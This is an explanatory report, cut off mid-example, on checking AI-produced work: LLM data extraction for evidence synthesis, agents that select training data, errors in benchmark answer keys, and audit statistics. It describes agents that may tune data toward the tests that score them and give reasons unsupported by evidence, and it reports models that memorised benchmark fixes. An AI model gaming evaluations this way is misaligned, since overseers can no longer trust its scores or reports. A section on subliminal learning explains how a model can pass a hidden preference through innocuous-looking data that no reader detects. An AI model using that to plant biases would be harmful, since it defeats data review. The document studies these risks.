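Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, report a much larger benefit from working with a model. Their system, TrialMind, used models such as GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Two participants each extracted data from five studies by hand and verified TrialMind's output for another five. Verifying was 23.5% more accurate than extracting by hand and took 63.4% less time.

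With two people and different papers in each condition, an easier set of papers or one person's habits could explain much of the improvement in accuracy. The time savings are more believable, because other evaluations also found large ones. Accuracy improved least for study design, which people can usually find in the abstract, and more for data deep in the paper.

Wang and colleagues also tested TrialMind without a person, and the results show where a verifier should look. In studies of immunotherapy, it was right on 95% of items about study design, 74% of those about the patients and 42% of the results. A more specialised procedure raised the figure for results to 70%. Of 76 errors with that procedure, only 3 were invented data. In 37, TrialMind left the field empty because it failed to find the data or didn't have the appendix that contained them. In the other 36, it gave an inaccurate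 value, such as the number of patients in the whole trial instead of the number with lung cancer.

Most evaluations of newer models measure only the model. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 384 items from eight papers on repeat knee surgery in young people. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* covers 117,889 data points and compares the time taken with and without a person, but its accuracy figures are for the model alone.

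| Evaluation | Models (year of release) | Model alone | After human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet (2023–24) | Not in the main results | 91.0% accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | 72–83% accuracy, depending on the topic | 23.5% more accurate than manual work |
| *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | F1 of 0.974 | Time only |
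| Vivekanantha and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Both fully correct on 82% of items | Not tested |
| Kosuri and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | F1 of 0.74–0.90, depending on the topic | Not tested |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B (2026) | 91.7% score | 95.2% with a perfect reviewer |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because every evaluation used different papers, fields and scoring rules. In the evaluation by Kosuri and colleagues, the three models' scores were within about 0.05 of each other on any one topic, while scores differed between topics by up to three times as much. Even a recent model can do badly on a difficult table. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes one attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract a cancer trial's results for different groups of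 patients. Of 12 rows, 8 contained an error, and the model left out 2. The same model got everything right when agents reread the paper and corrected the first draft.

Vivekanantha and colleagues suggest using two models as a first pass before human verification, partly because they report that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of items. But their results table shows 339 of 384, or 88.3%. GPT-5.2 gave wrong or incomplete answers on 56 items, and Gemini 3 Pro did too on 45 of those. For most of those 45, both answers were partly right but left out a detail, such as one of several types of graft. A person who checked only the items where the models disagreed would have missed many of these omissions.

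Human checking now takes up nearly all the time in AI-assisted data extraction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 4.5 minutes per article on its own and 64.5 minutes with human verification, while people without AI took about 240 minutes. The extra hour of checking may be worthwhile, but few studies of recent models measure how many errors it removes.

### When the reference is wrong

Researchers score a model against a table of correct answers, which people usually make. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, 11% of the data were wrong after one person extracted them and another checked them. In the earlier test on ten trials, Claude 2 exposed 21 minor errors among 160 items that people had extracted. One was a standard deviation of 1.1 that should have been 11.1.

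That slip concerned how long patients had been ill, so it did little harm. The same slip in a trial's results could matter a great deal. The simplest kind of meta-analysis weights each trial by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard error). If a trial's standard deviations are all ten times too small, its variance is a hundred times too small, and the trial gets a hundred times its proper weight.

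In some disagreements, neither team is wrong. In Gartlehner's example, one team extracted intention-to-treat results, which count everyone assigned to a treatment, while the other extracted per-protocol results, which count only those who followed it. The paper reported both, and the definition hadn't said which to use. The two tables differed on 22.8% of the elements, but the teams' published error rates add up to only 20.0%, so on at least 2.8% of the elements, or about 260, the teams gave different answers and the adjudicators found neither wrong.

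Kosuri and colleagues found a much larger share when they examined 1,003 differences between the models' output and published reviews. They attributed 68% to the reference data, unclear definitions or the scoring, and 30% to real model errors. Nearly half of those errors were missing rows or values wrongly marked as not reported, and most of the rest were numbers copied from the wrong group, time point or column.

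The 68% is probably less reliable than it looks. An LLM helped classify each difference before an expert verified its labels, so those labels may have anchored the expert. The researchers had also built the system they were assessing, and they deliberately chose many papers with low scores. Still, when a model's value differs from a published one, the result is a good reason to open the paper before blaming the model.

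*EviStreams* also suggests that experts can prevent errors by writing better definitions. Each field has a description, hints about where to look, rules and examples. One rule, for instance, is to extract the number of patients analysed instead of the number enrolled. Removing everything except the description lowered Claude's F1 score on one form from 0.724 to 0.247, though the typical effect on other forms was small. Kosuri and colleagues refined the definitions on papers from the same collections they later used for scoring, which may have inflated the results. But a review team would do much the same, testing its form on a few of its own papers and correcting the definitions before extracting the rest.

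The two reviewers in this system don't see each other's answers, but both start from the value the model has filled in, so anchoring could lead them to the same mistake. For the most important outcomes, one reviewer could extract the number from the paper without seeing the model's value.

### Testing the current recommendations

*Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit et al., 2025) sets out the position of Cochrane's Rapid Reviews Methods Group. The group advises review authors not to fully automate any step with AI and to have a person verify all AI output. When only one person extracts the data, the group encourages using AI as a second checker.

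Full verification makes sense at the error rates the group cites. In earlier studies, AI tools extracted between 4% and 31% of data wrongly, with a median of 14%. At 14%, a verifier who catches 80% of the errors would have to spoil more than 13% of the correct values to make the table worse. The case for verification is weaker with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because if only 2–3% of the data are wrong, the reviewer from the complaints example would roughly break even. But verification would probably still help, since someone comparing printed numbers should spoil far fewer correct values than someone judging topics. The group also wants a named person to be responsible for the result, and a more accurate model wouldn't change that.

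How well AI works as a second checker depends on how people use it. In autumn 2024, researchers asked an LLM to review a table of human extractions that contained deliberate errors, and it missed most of the errors, according to *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025). Current models may do much better, but authors should test them with a few planted errors before relying on them. Some authors already use AI as a second checker. *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination*, a review of a vaccine that protects infants, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 helped verify extraction decisions against the papers, while the human author made the final decisions.

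Another way is to have the model extract the data without seeing the person's answers and then compare the two. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues propose this in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, with a second person to reconcile the differences. ChatGPT and the research tool Elicit scored between 88.8% and 92.2% against data that two people had extracted. As in blind review, the model can't simply accept the person's value. A comparison of this kind with Claude 2 exposed the 21 human errors. The comparison can also help with omissions, since a value that only one side found will show up as a difference.

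Verifying everything takes time, so Zhang and Fu (2026) suggest concentrating on the riskiest parts. Their paper, *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, comments on Quicker, an LLM system that drafts medical recommendations in 20 to 40 minutes. They propose that people check the main outcomes and key effect estimates of the most influential trials, along with a sample of borderline decisions about which studies to include. They describe the proposal as untested.

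Several results support using the type of field to choose which data people check. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude made 98 errors in 1,873 items, 79 of them in numbers of participants. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that ChatGPT-4o, from 2024, extracted 82% of background items without error but only 64% of outcome data. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial review platform on studies of the costs of pancreatic cancer. The platform got 25% of the cost data wrong, compared with 9% of the data on patients. But it also left out 18% of the data on patients, so reviewers who were sent only the cost data would have missed most of those omissions.

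The evidence is weaker for software that selects individual values for review based on their apparent risk. The system that corrected Gemini's errors flags values it rates as low or medium confidence, usually no more than 10% of the data. Its developers say the flags captured most of the inaccurate values but give no count. In the test by Ahuja and colleagues, the 15.6% of fields queued for review contained only about 40% of the errors.

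For about 70% of items, the extraction system in *ReviewPilot* (2026) produced both a correct value and a supporting quotation that software could find in the paper. Someone still has to judge whether the quotation supports the value, because a sentence about all the patients in a trial may contain a number that the table gives for only one group.

For most reviews, people should therefore check every number that enters the meta-analysis, including those from less influential trials, and look for missing groups and time points in each paper. They could check only a sample of the descriptive fields. A sample isn't enough for the results because, in Zhang and Fu's own example, Quicker's extraction of numerical data was only about 72% precise. If a sample has a similar error rate, the team has to recheck every field of that type.

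## Checking datasets used to train and test AI models

People can check a systematic review field by field because each value has a source. A training set, the examples a model learns from, is harder to check this way because every example can be correct while the set as a whole is unfit for its purpose. The training set may also overlap with the test set, the separate examples used to measure how well the model works.

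Suppose the complaints office wants to train a classifier on its 100,000 labelled complaints, and an employee reads 500 of them at random. This gives the office a fair idea of how many labels are wrong. It gives much less information about the following:

- Source balance: one branch may have supplied 60% of the complaints, which the employee would notice only by keeping a tally.
- Duplication: if 5,000 complaints appear twice, there is only about a 12% chance that the 500 include both copies of any of them.
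- Coverage: the table may contain no complaints about the app that the company launched last month, and reading the complaints it does contain won't bring the missing ones to mind.
- Overlap with the test set: a complaint looks the same whether or not the test set contains a copy.

Software can count sources and find duplicates across the whole table within seconds. But somebody has to decide what balance of sources is right, and that depends on what the office wants the classifier to do.

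### Agents that choose training data

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, introduce Curation-Bench, which tests whether coding agents can make such choices. In the main task, an agent picks 10,000 examples from a pool of about 665,000, most of them conversations about a picture. It works in rounds:

1. The agent inspects the pool and any earlier results, then writes a script that selects the examples.
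2. Software checks the selection and sends it back if it breaks the rules.
3. A fixed pipeline trains the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on the selection. The agent can't change the training settings.
4. The pipeline scores the trained model on eight benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions, and returns the scores.
5. The agent writes a note with its reasons and revises the script.

A session has ten rounds, and its best score counts. The agents' scores below are averages over three sessions.

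| Training data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 random examples, average of ten selections | 31.9 |
| 10,000 random examples, best of ten selections | 32.5 |
| 10,000 examples chosen by the published methods ARDS, ICONS and LESS | 33.2, 33.3 and 33.6 |
| 10,000 examples chosen by Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 examples chosen by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
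| 100,000 random examples | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

Claude Code did about as well as the best published method, and the 10,000 examples it selected worked as well as 100,000 random ones. It beat the random average by 1.8 points, but some of that lead comes from having ten tries. Keeping the best of ten random selections adds 0.6 points by chance, a third of the lead.

The agents' reasons were weaker than their scores. In their notes, the agents often gave goals such as "increase diversity" or "balance domains" without citing evidence for them. An LLM judge rated 57% of Claude Code's rounds as based on concrete evidence, such as earlier results or the model's mistakes, and 47% as shallow adjustments. Most changes only altered how many examples came from each source. In one session that Kang and colleagues print in full, the last two improvements raised the score from 33.63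 to 33.70 and then to 33.74. Scores vary by about 0.3 between random selections, so those two changes may have achieved nothing.

Kang and colleagues then tried giving Claude Code more guidance. A list of possible strategies or optional papers hardly changed its scores. In a stricter version, the agent had to choose a published method in every round, explain why it applied, adapt it to the data and turn it into code. The average rose only to 34.0, but the best session reached 34.9, more than ICONS achieved with 100,000 examples (34.5). The winning script picked the examples that the model found hardest to predict, then dropped the very hardest because they were probably garbled. There were only three sessions and their scores varied widely, so the stricter version seems to produce an occasional very good result rather than a reliable improvement.

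In another strict version, the agent had to write down an observation, a hypothesis and the expected effect before each change, and cite evidence. The share of rounds with concrete evidence rose to 91% and shallow changes fell to 9%, but the average score dropped to 32.9. A reviewer who approved datasets by reading the agent's reasons would have preferred these sessions to the ones with better results. Opus 4.7 both made the choices and judged them, so its labels deserve some caution, but the scores don't depend on them.

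### Decisions for a person and checks for software

A person adds little by checking that the agents' work runs. The agents caused fewer than ten crashes in more than 500 rounds, and software checks that each selection has the right columns and number of rows.

It then checks for overlap with the test questions, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It searches for question-and-answer pairs that are identical to a test item or share most of their eight-word sequences with one. If exact matches for any benchmark reach 10%, or near matches reach 20%, the agent has to change the selection. At half those levels, the agent gets a warning but can continue. A person should see those warnings. The check compares only text, so a picture from a test could get through if its question were reworded.

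The choice of benchmarks matters more, because the agent will give up any ability they don't measure. All eight benchmarks test how well a model answers questions about images. The pool also contains 40,688 conversations without images, and in the printed session the agent dropped all of them in its first round. When it put 500 back, the score fell to 32.06, so it removed them again. That makes sense for a model that will only answer questions about images, but it could be a mistake if people will also use it for ordinary conversation. A reviewer could find no fault with any of the 10,000 chosen examples, but a table of sources before and after selection would quickly show that the conversations without images were gone.

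The same table would show which sources the agent had increased. TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, makes up 3.3% of the pool, so a random selection would include about 330 of its examples, but the agent's final selection had 2,250. A person who knows what the model is for can judge whether it needs that many training examples about reading signs and labels, or whether the agent was preparing it for a benchmark.

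Kang and colleagues warn that agents may remove underrepresented examples or fit the data too closely to the tests, and they recommend evaluations that the agent hasn't used. Their own scores probably overstate how well the model would do elsewhere, because they come from the eight benchmarks that guided the agent's choices. In longer sessions the average score kept rising up to 50 rounds, but the extra rounds also gave the agent more opportunities to fit those benchmarks. For the complaints classifier, the office should therefore set aside some complaints and never show the agent any score based on them. It should also decide in advance how well the classifier must recognise safety complaints, since an agent that sees only overall accuracy could drop a rare category with little effect on that score.

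### A preference carried by lists of numbers

Some influences on a model are invisible even to someone who reads the entire training set. Cloud and colleagues described one in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small changes:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, for example cats.
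2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student" on 10,000 of these lists, which means training it further. The student starts as a copy of the same model and never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

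The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in a smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one of the tests Nief and colleagues ran on that model, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 9% to 50%.

Cloud and colleagues also explained the effect mathematically. If the teacher and student start from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a small training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. The effect didn't appear when the models started from different random weights, so a shared base model seemed necessary.

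In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it isn't, although it makes the effect much stronger. They used families of small models with known starting weights and training data. For each student that learned from a biased teacher, they trained control students on numbers from an unbiased one. They then counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did.

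| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

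All rows except the last are for Pythia models. The increases across different models are mostly small, but a few are large, including one of 61 points where both the weights and the order differed.

Another test by Tang and colleagues shows why reading the lists doesn't help. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random draws that had the same frequencies. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. Because each number was drawn independently, no single list could contain the preference, and the remaining effect came from the frequencies across the whole dataset. A careful analyst could find that some numbers were slightly too common, but would have no way of knowing that they conveyed a preference for elephants.

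The effect also depends on how people train and test the student. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights, and concluded that LoRA causes it. That conclusion is too broad, because Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in a small Pythia model while training all the weights. The wording of the prompt matters too. One student, trained with an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when the test used the same instruction, and in 1% when the test used Qwen's usual one. Behavioural tests that use only one prompt can therefore also miss a hidden preference.

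Related methods work with ordinary text. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset of concise answers passed biases between model families. None of the defences they tried could reliably detect those biases in the data. An agent can also pass on a bias without writing anything. In logit-linear selection, researchers take existing pairs of better and worse answers and keep those where a biased model prefers the better answer more strongly than an unbiased model does. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) groups this method with others that leave little or no trace for a human reader or an LLM judge. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar transfer in models that process images, and finds that it grows stronger with more data from the teacher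 model.

By reading a sample, an office can still check whether the examples are relevant and correctly labelled, but not whether they carry a preference from the model that wrote or selected them. A provenance record is more useful for this because it can identify that model, and the office can then avoid fine-tuning a model from the same family. When the stakes are higher, the office can train one model on the agent's data and another on comparable data from elsewhere, then compare their behaviour under several prompts. Even this comparison works best when someone knows what to ask about, as the researchers did because they had chosen the animal themselves.

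Researchers deliberately planted a preference in these experiments, so the results don't show that ordinary LLM labelling passes on anything harmful. In a complaints classifier, wrong topic labels are a much more likely problem.

### Five minutes for each difficult question

Test sets are usually small enough for people to check every item, and one wrong answer affects the score of every model tested. The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 difficult questions (3,000 in an early version of the paper) from specialists in dozens of subjects. Reviewers approved the questions, but they didn't have to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

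Five minutes is especially short to review questions chosen this way. A question qualified only if leading AI models got it wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer passes that test easily because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The rule removes 760 sound questions and keeps the remaining 190, along with nearly all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21% before review begins.

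A reviewer who checks quickly can even confirm a wrong answer. One question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the official answer is one hour. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for research, and an independent expert concluded that the one-hour limit applies only to vials, so a pharmacist should use an ampule immediately. But a set of slides online appears to support the official answer, and a reviewer with five minutes might well find the slides and accept the answer.

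FutureHouse used an AI agent that searches the literature and some human experts to check all 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

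That result covers only two subjects and can't be generalized to the whole exam, which also includes mathematics and the humanities. In later revisions of their paper, Phan and colleagues reported two audits of sampled questions and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers. They also rechecked questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question, which is closer to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how disagreements were counted, and a dissenting expert can also be wrong. Phan and colleagues have since started HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they keep updating.

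*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recheck and covers all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, which revealed cases where they consistently disagreed with the official answer. Internal experts then made the decision. If a question looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the internal experts settled on a final version.

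The project kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The share of original answers that were right could be higher than the 27% of questions kept unchanged, because some revisions concern the explanation rather than the answer. Some questions are uncertain because the project lacked the right specialist or because the subject has no firm way to settle them.

Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer had been wrong. If scores on other items barely changed, roughly a quarter of the items had such an error, which is in line with the higher audit figures. But the reviewers saw the models' answers before deciding which official answers to change. This could have biased the new answers towards the models' answers and raised the models' scores, as can happen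 when people correct labels after seeing a model's suggestion. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, so a check by people who hadn't seen any model's answers would be useful.

### Problems that three engineers had already approved

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. For each of its 500 problems, the model gets a description of the bug and the code before the fix. Automatic tests that the model doesn't see then check its solution. OpenAI created this version in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had many unfair tests and vague descriptions. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three independent reviews of each, and OpenAI kept 500.

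In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a second review. It covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
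|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation and reject other correct solutions | 35.5% |
| Tests check for something that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it audited (59.4%), so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failure. Nobody rechecked the other 362 problems. Few of them probably have tests that reject correct solutions, since o3 solved them repeatedly, but they could have tests that accept wrong solutions, which an audit of failures would not find. To estimate the error rate of the whole benchmark, OpenAI would have had to include a random sample of the problems that o3 solved.

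The audit also doesn't show what share of the faulty problems the first reviewers caught. At least 82 faulty problems got past them, but nobody knows how many of the rejected problems were faulty.

One of the missed faults shows how hard they can be to notice. A description asked for a tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named, so a working solution with any other function name failed. The test file looks normal to someone who has just read the official fix, because the fix contains that function. Running several different correct solutions through the tests would reveal the problem even if no reviewer had thought of it.

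The software and its fixes are public, and OpenAI also found that models had learned some of them in training. Reviewers could not have detected this by reading the problems. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the release notes that introduced it.

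Curation-Bench can search for overlap because it has both the training data and the test questions. OpenAI couldn't search other companies' training data, so it had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much they revealed. Every model tested could reproduce some fixes or descriptions. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, close to the 83.6% a model would get if it solved everything except the 82 faulty problems. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends a different one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI was criticising its own earlier work, which makes its findings about the tests more believable.

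### Three rounds of expert review

A more demanding review might have caught these faults before release. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SGR-BENCH*, describe one for a benchmark of 100 tasks in which an agent has to find data on specialised websites. The answers appear only after the agent sets the right filters or search options. An LLM drafted the questions, answers and solutions, and each task that passed an initial screening then went through three rounds with trained reviewers:

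1. Reviewers solved the task from scratch to confirm that the answer was right, unique and supported by the source.
2. They followed the official solution to confirm that every important step was necessary.
3. They tried to cheat by looking for a page that already contained the answer or some other shortcut.

If a task failed any round, the team corrected it and repeated the checks, or removed it.

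This avoids several of the problems with the other two benchmarks. Someone who has to solve a task can't approve it after five minutes of reading, and an answer that differs from the answer key can reveal a vague question as well as a wrong key. The initial screening also used an AI model more carefully than Humanity's Last Exam did. It removed tasks that the model solved easily and those on which it made no progress, because a lack of progress often meant the task was faulty.

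Li and colleagues didn't measure how well the review worked, however. Their account of it omits how many tasks failed each round, how often reviewers disagreed and how many faults remained at the end. The design is a good reason to expect fewer errors than in a benchmark with a five-minute check, but SWE-bench Verified also had a sensible design, with three independent experts for every problem. Including a few tasks with deliberately wrong answers in the first round would have shown whether the reviewers solved each task themselves or mostly confirmed the answer they were given.

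Reviewers can also use the agents' failures to check the answer key. The best system reached an F1 score of only 66% on individual items, and Li and colleagues examined 156 failed runs to find the agents' mistakes. If several unrelated agents give the same "wrong" answer to a task, someone should solve it again before concluding that the agents are wrong. Someone should also re-solve some of the tasks where the agents' answers matched the key, since both can contain the same mistake, particularly when an LLM drafted the key.

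## Measuring the errors that remain and the reviewers who look for them

Li and colleagues described three careful rounds of review but didn't report how many faulty tasks got through. Similarly, the complaints office's review log shows how many labels its employee approved, how many they changed and how long they took, but the office doesn't know how many labels are still wrong.

### Approval rates, override rates and time

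As with permission prompts, a 97% approval rate is right if 97% of the work is good, but careless review can produce it too. The share of records that a reviewer changes, or override rate, depends on the agent's error rate e, the detection rate d and the overcorrection rate o:

override rate = ed + (1 − e)o

In every row of the table below, a reviewer changes 3% of 1,000 labels, but that single figure isn't enough to work out three unknowns. The last column assumes that changing a wrong label always fixes it.

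| Agent's error rate | Detection rate | Overcorrection rate | Wrong labels before review | Wrong labels after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 0.2% | 30 | 4 |
| 3% | 3% | 3% | 30 | 58 |
| 10% | 30% | 0% | 100 | 70 |

The override rate is more useful when the office has a separate estimate of the agent's error rate. If 10% of the labels were wrong and the employee changed 3% of all labels, they can't have caught more than 30% of the errors. But managers shouldn't set a target for overrides, because an employee can meet it by changing labels at random.

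Review times can identify only the most hurried reviewers. Nobody can read a 200-word complaint in two seconds, so a log full of two-second approvals is good evidence of rubber-stamping. A one-minute approval is only weak evidence that the reviewer judged correctly, because participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues spent as long on the suggestions they misjudged as on those they judged correctly.

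### Auditing a random sample

To estimate how many errors remain, the office can audit 300 records drawn at random from the finished table. Someone who didn't take part in the review checks each record against the original complaint, preferably reading the complaint before seeing the label.

If the auditor finds no errors in the 300 records, the office can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct records would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. For n records without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 records. The size of the table hardly affects these limits, so 300 records reveal about as much about a million complaints as about 100,000.

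This calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error. If they notice only half, the 1% limit applies to the errors they would notice, and the true error rate could be almost 2%.

| Errors found in 300 records | Upper limit if the auditor notices every error | Upper limit if the auditor notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 6.9% |
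| 10 | 5.6% | 11.2% |

The sample has to be random. Auditing only the records that fell below a confidence threshold doesn't measure the error rate among those the office accepted automatically. But a random sample can still miss small groups. If 1% of complaints concern safety, a sample of 300 records will contain about three of them, so the office should draw a separate sample of safety complaints. It should include some complaints that the agent filed under other topics, since the agent may have missed safety complaints there.

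A sample of the finished table can't include the 400 complaints lost in the join, so the auditor can instead draw 300 complaints from the branches' original files and search for each one in the table. Since 400 of the 100,400 original complaints are missing, the sample has about a 70% chance of including at least one of them. A row count would reveal the loss with certainty, but the sample might also turn up complaints that are in the table with the wrong date or text.

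### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

Auditors make the same two kinds of mistake as reviewers. If an auditor flags a share a of the sample, some of those flags are false alarms, and some errors have no flag. The formula for the override rate describes the auditor's flags too, and solving it for the error rate gives

e = (a − o)/(d − o)

Suppose the auditor flags 20 of 500 records, so a is 0.04, and suppose d is 0.8 and o is 0.02. The estimated error rate is then (0.04 − 0.02)/(0.8 − 0.02), or about 2.6%, and about ten of the 20 flags would be false alarms.

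The estimate depends heavily on the overcorrection rate, o. It would be 3.8% if o were 1%, and 1.3% if o were 3%. At 4% it would be zero, because false alarms alone would explain every flag.

That makes o worth measuring precisely, which takes many records. If the auditor wrongly flags 4 of 200 records known to be correct, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%. The office then couldn't rule out that the agent had made no errors. With 40 wrong flags in 2,000 records, the interval narrows to about 1.5–2.7%, and the estimate of the agent's error rate would lie between 1.7% and 3.2%. Allowing for chance in the audit sample and in the detection rate would widen that range.

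A quicker solution is to have a second person examine the 20 flagged records. If they confirm ten, the office can treat o as zero and divide the confirmed 2% by the detection rate, which gives 2.5%. This takes perhaps half an hour, but the second person has to feel free to disagree with the flags.

The formula gives no answer when d equals o, because the flags then carry no information. An audit that reports suspiciously few errors is also a warning. An auditor who usually flags 2% of correct records by mistake would report no errors in 300 records only about once in 430 audits, even if every record were correct. An auditor who does report none may have become more cautious about flagging or stopped reading closely, and in either case the old detection rate no longer applies.

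### Planting errors to test reviewers

An audit alone gives a poor estimate of the detection rate when errors are rare. If the agent gets 1% of labels wrong, a sample of 500 contains about five errors, and catching four of five is weak evidence of anything. The office can get more errors to score by planting some:

1. It picks records whose correct labels it has already established with care.
2. In a copy of the review queue, it gives some of these records wrong labels and leaves the rest correct. It keeps the list where reviewers can't see it.
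3. Reviewers work through the queue as usual.
4. The share of planted errors they catch estimates the detection rate, and the share of the known correct labels they change estimates the overcorrection rate.
5. Software restores the correct label on every planted record and confirms this against the list before release.

If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. A colleague who catches 35 may be just as good. If the reviewer caught 160 of 200, the interval would narrow to 74% to 85%. An office can also pool results across reviewers, as Anthropic did when it showed one dangerous command to each of more than a thousand testers, but one seeded error per person is too few to identify the weak reviewers.

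Seeded errors are easy to make too obvious. Suppose nine in ten of an office's seeds are misspellings, while eight in ten of the agent's real errors involve the rules. At the detection rates Beck and colleagues measured (82% for misspellings and 31% for errors that involve the rules), a reviewer would catch 77% of the seeds but only 41% of the real errors. The office can make better seeds by copying the agent's mistakes from earlier tables, in the same proportions. These seeds will still lack any kind of mistake that nobody has noticed.

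Seeded errors shouldn't be too common, since people miss fewer targets when there are more of them. Fifty seeded errors among 500 records would raise the error rate by almost ten percentage points and probably make the reviewer look better than they are. Among 5,000 records, they would add only about one point. At a minute per record, reviewing 5,000 takes 83 hours, so seeding works better spread over several weeks than as a test in one afternoon.

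The most serious risk of planting errors is that some stay in the data. The reviewer who caught 40 of the 50 missed ten, and may have given some of the 40 a different wrong label. The office should therefore plant errors in a copy and afterwards restore all 50 records, including those that reviewers appear to have fixed.

Seeds can also mislead a conscientious reviewer. Someone who finds three planted date errors from one branch may reasonably conclude that the date rule is wrong and rewrite the script, which would damage thousands of correct dates. Whoever keeps the list of seeds should check it before anyone changes a rule. The office should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not where. Some will pay more attention, which does no harm if the seeding is permanent.

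### Estimating unseen errors from two reviewers

Two people who check the same records separately can provide an estimate without seeds. Suppose Ana finds 40 errors, Ben finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Ana found 20 of Ben's 30, which suggests that she catches about two-thirds of all errors. Her 40 would then be two-thirds of 60:

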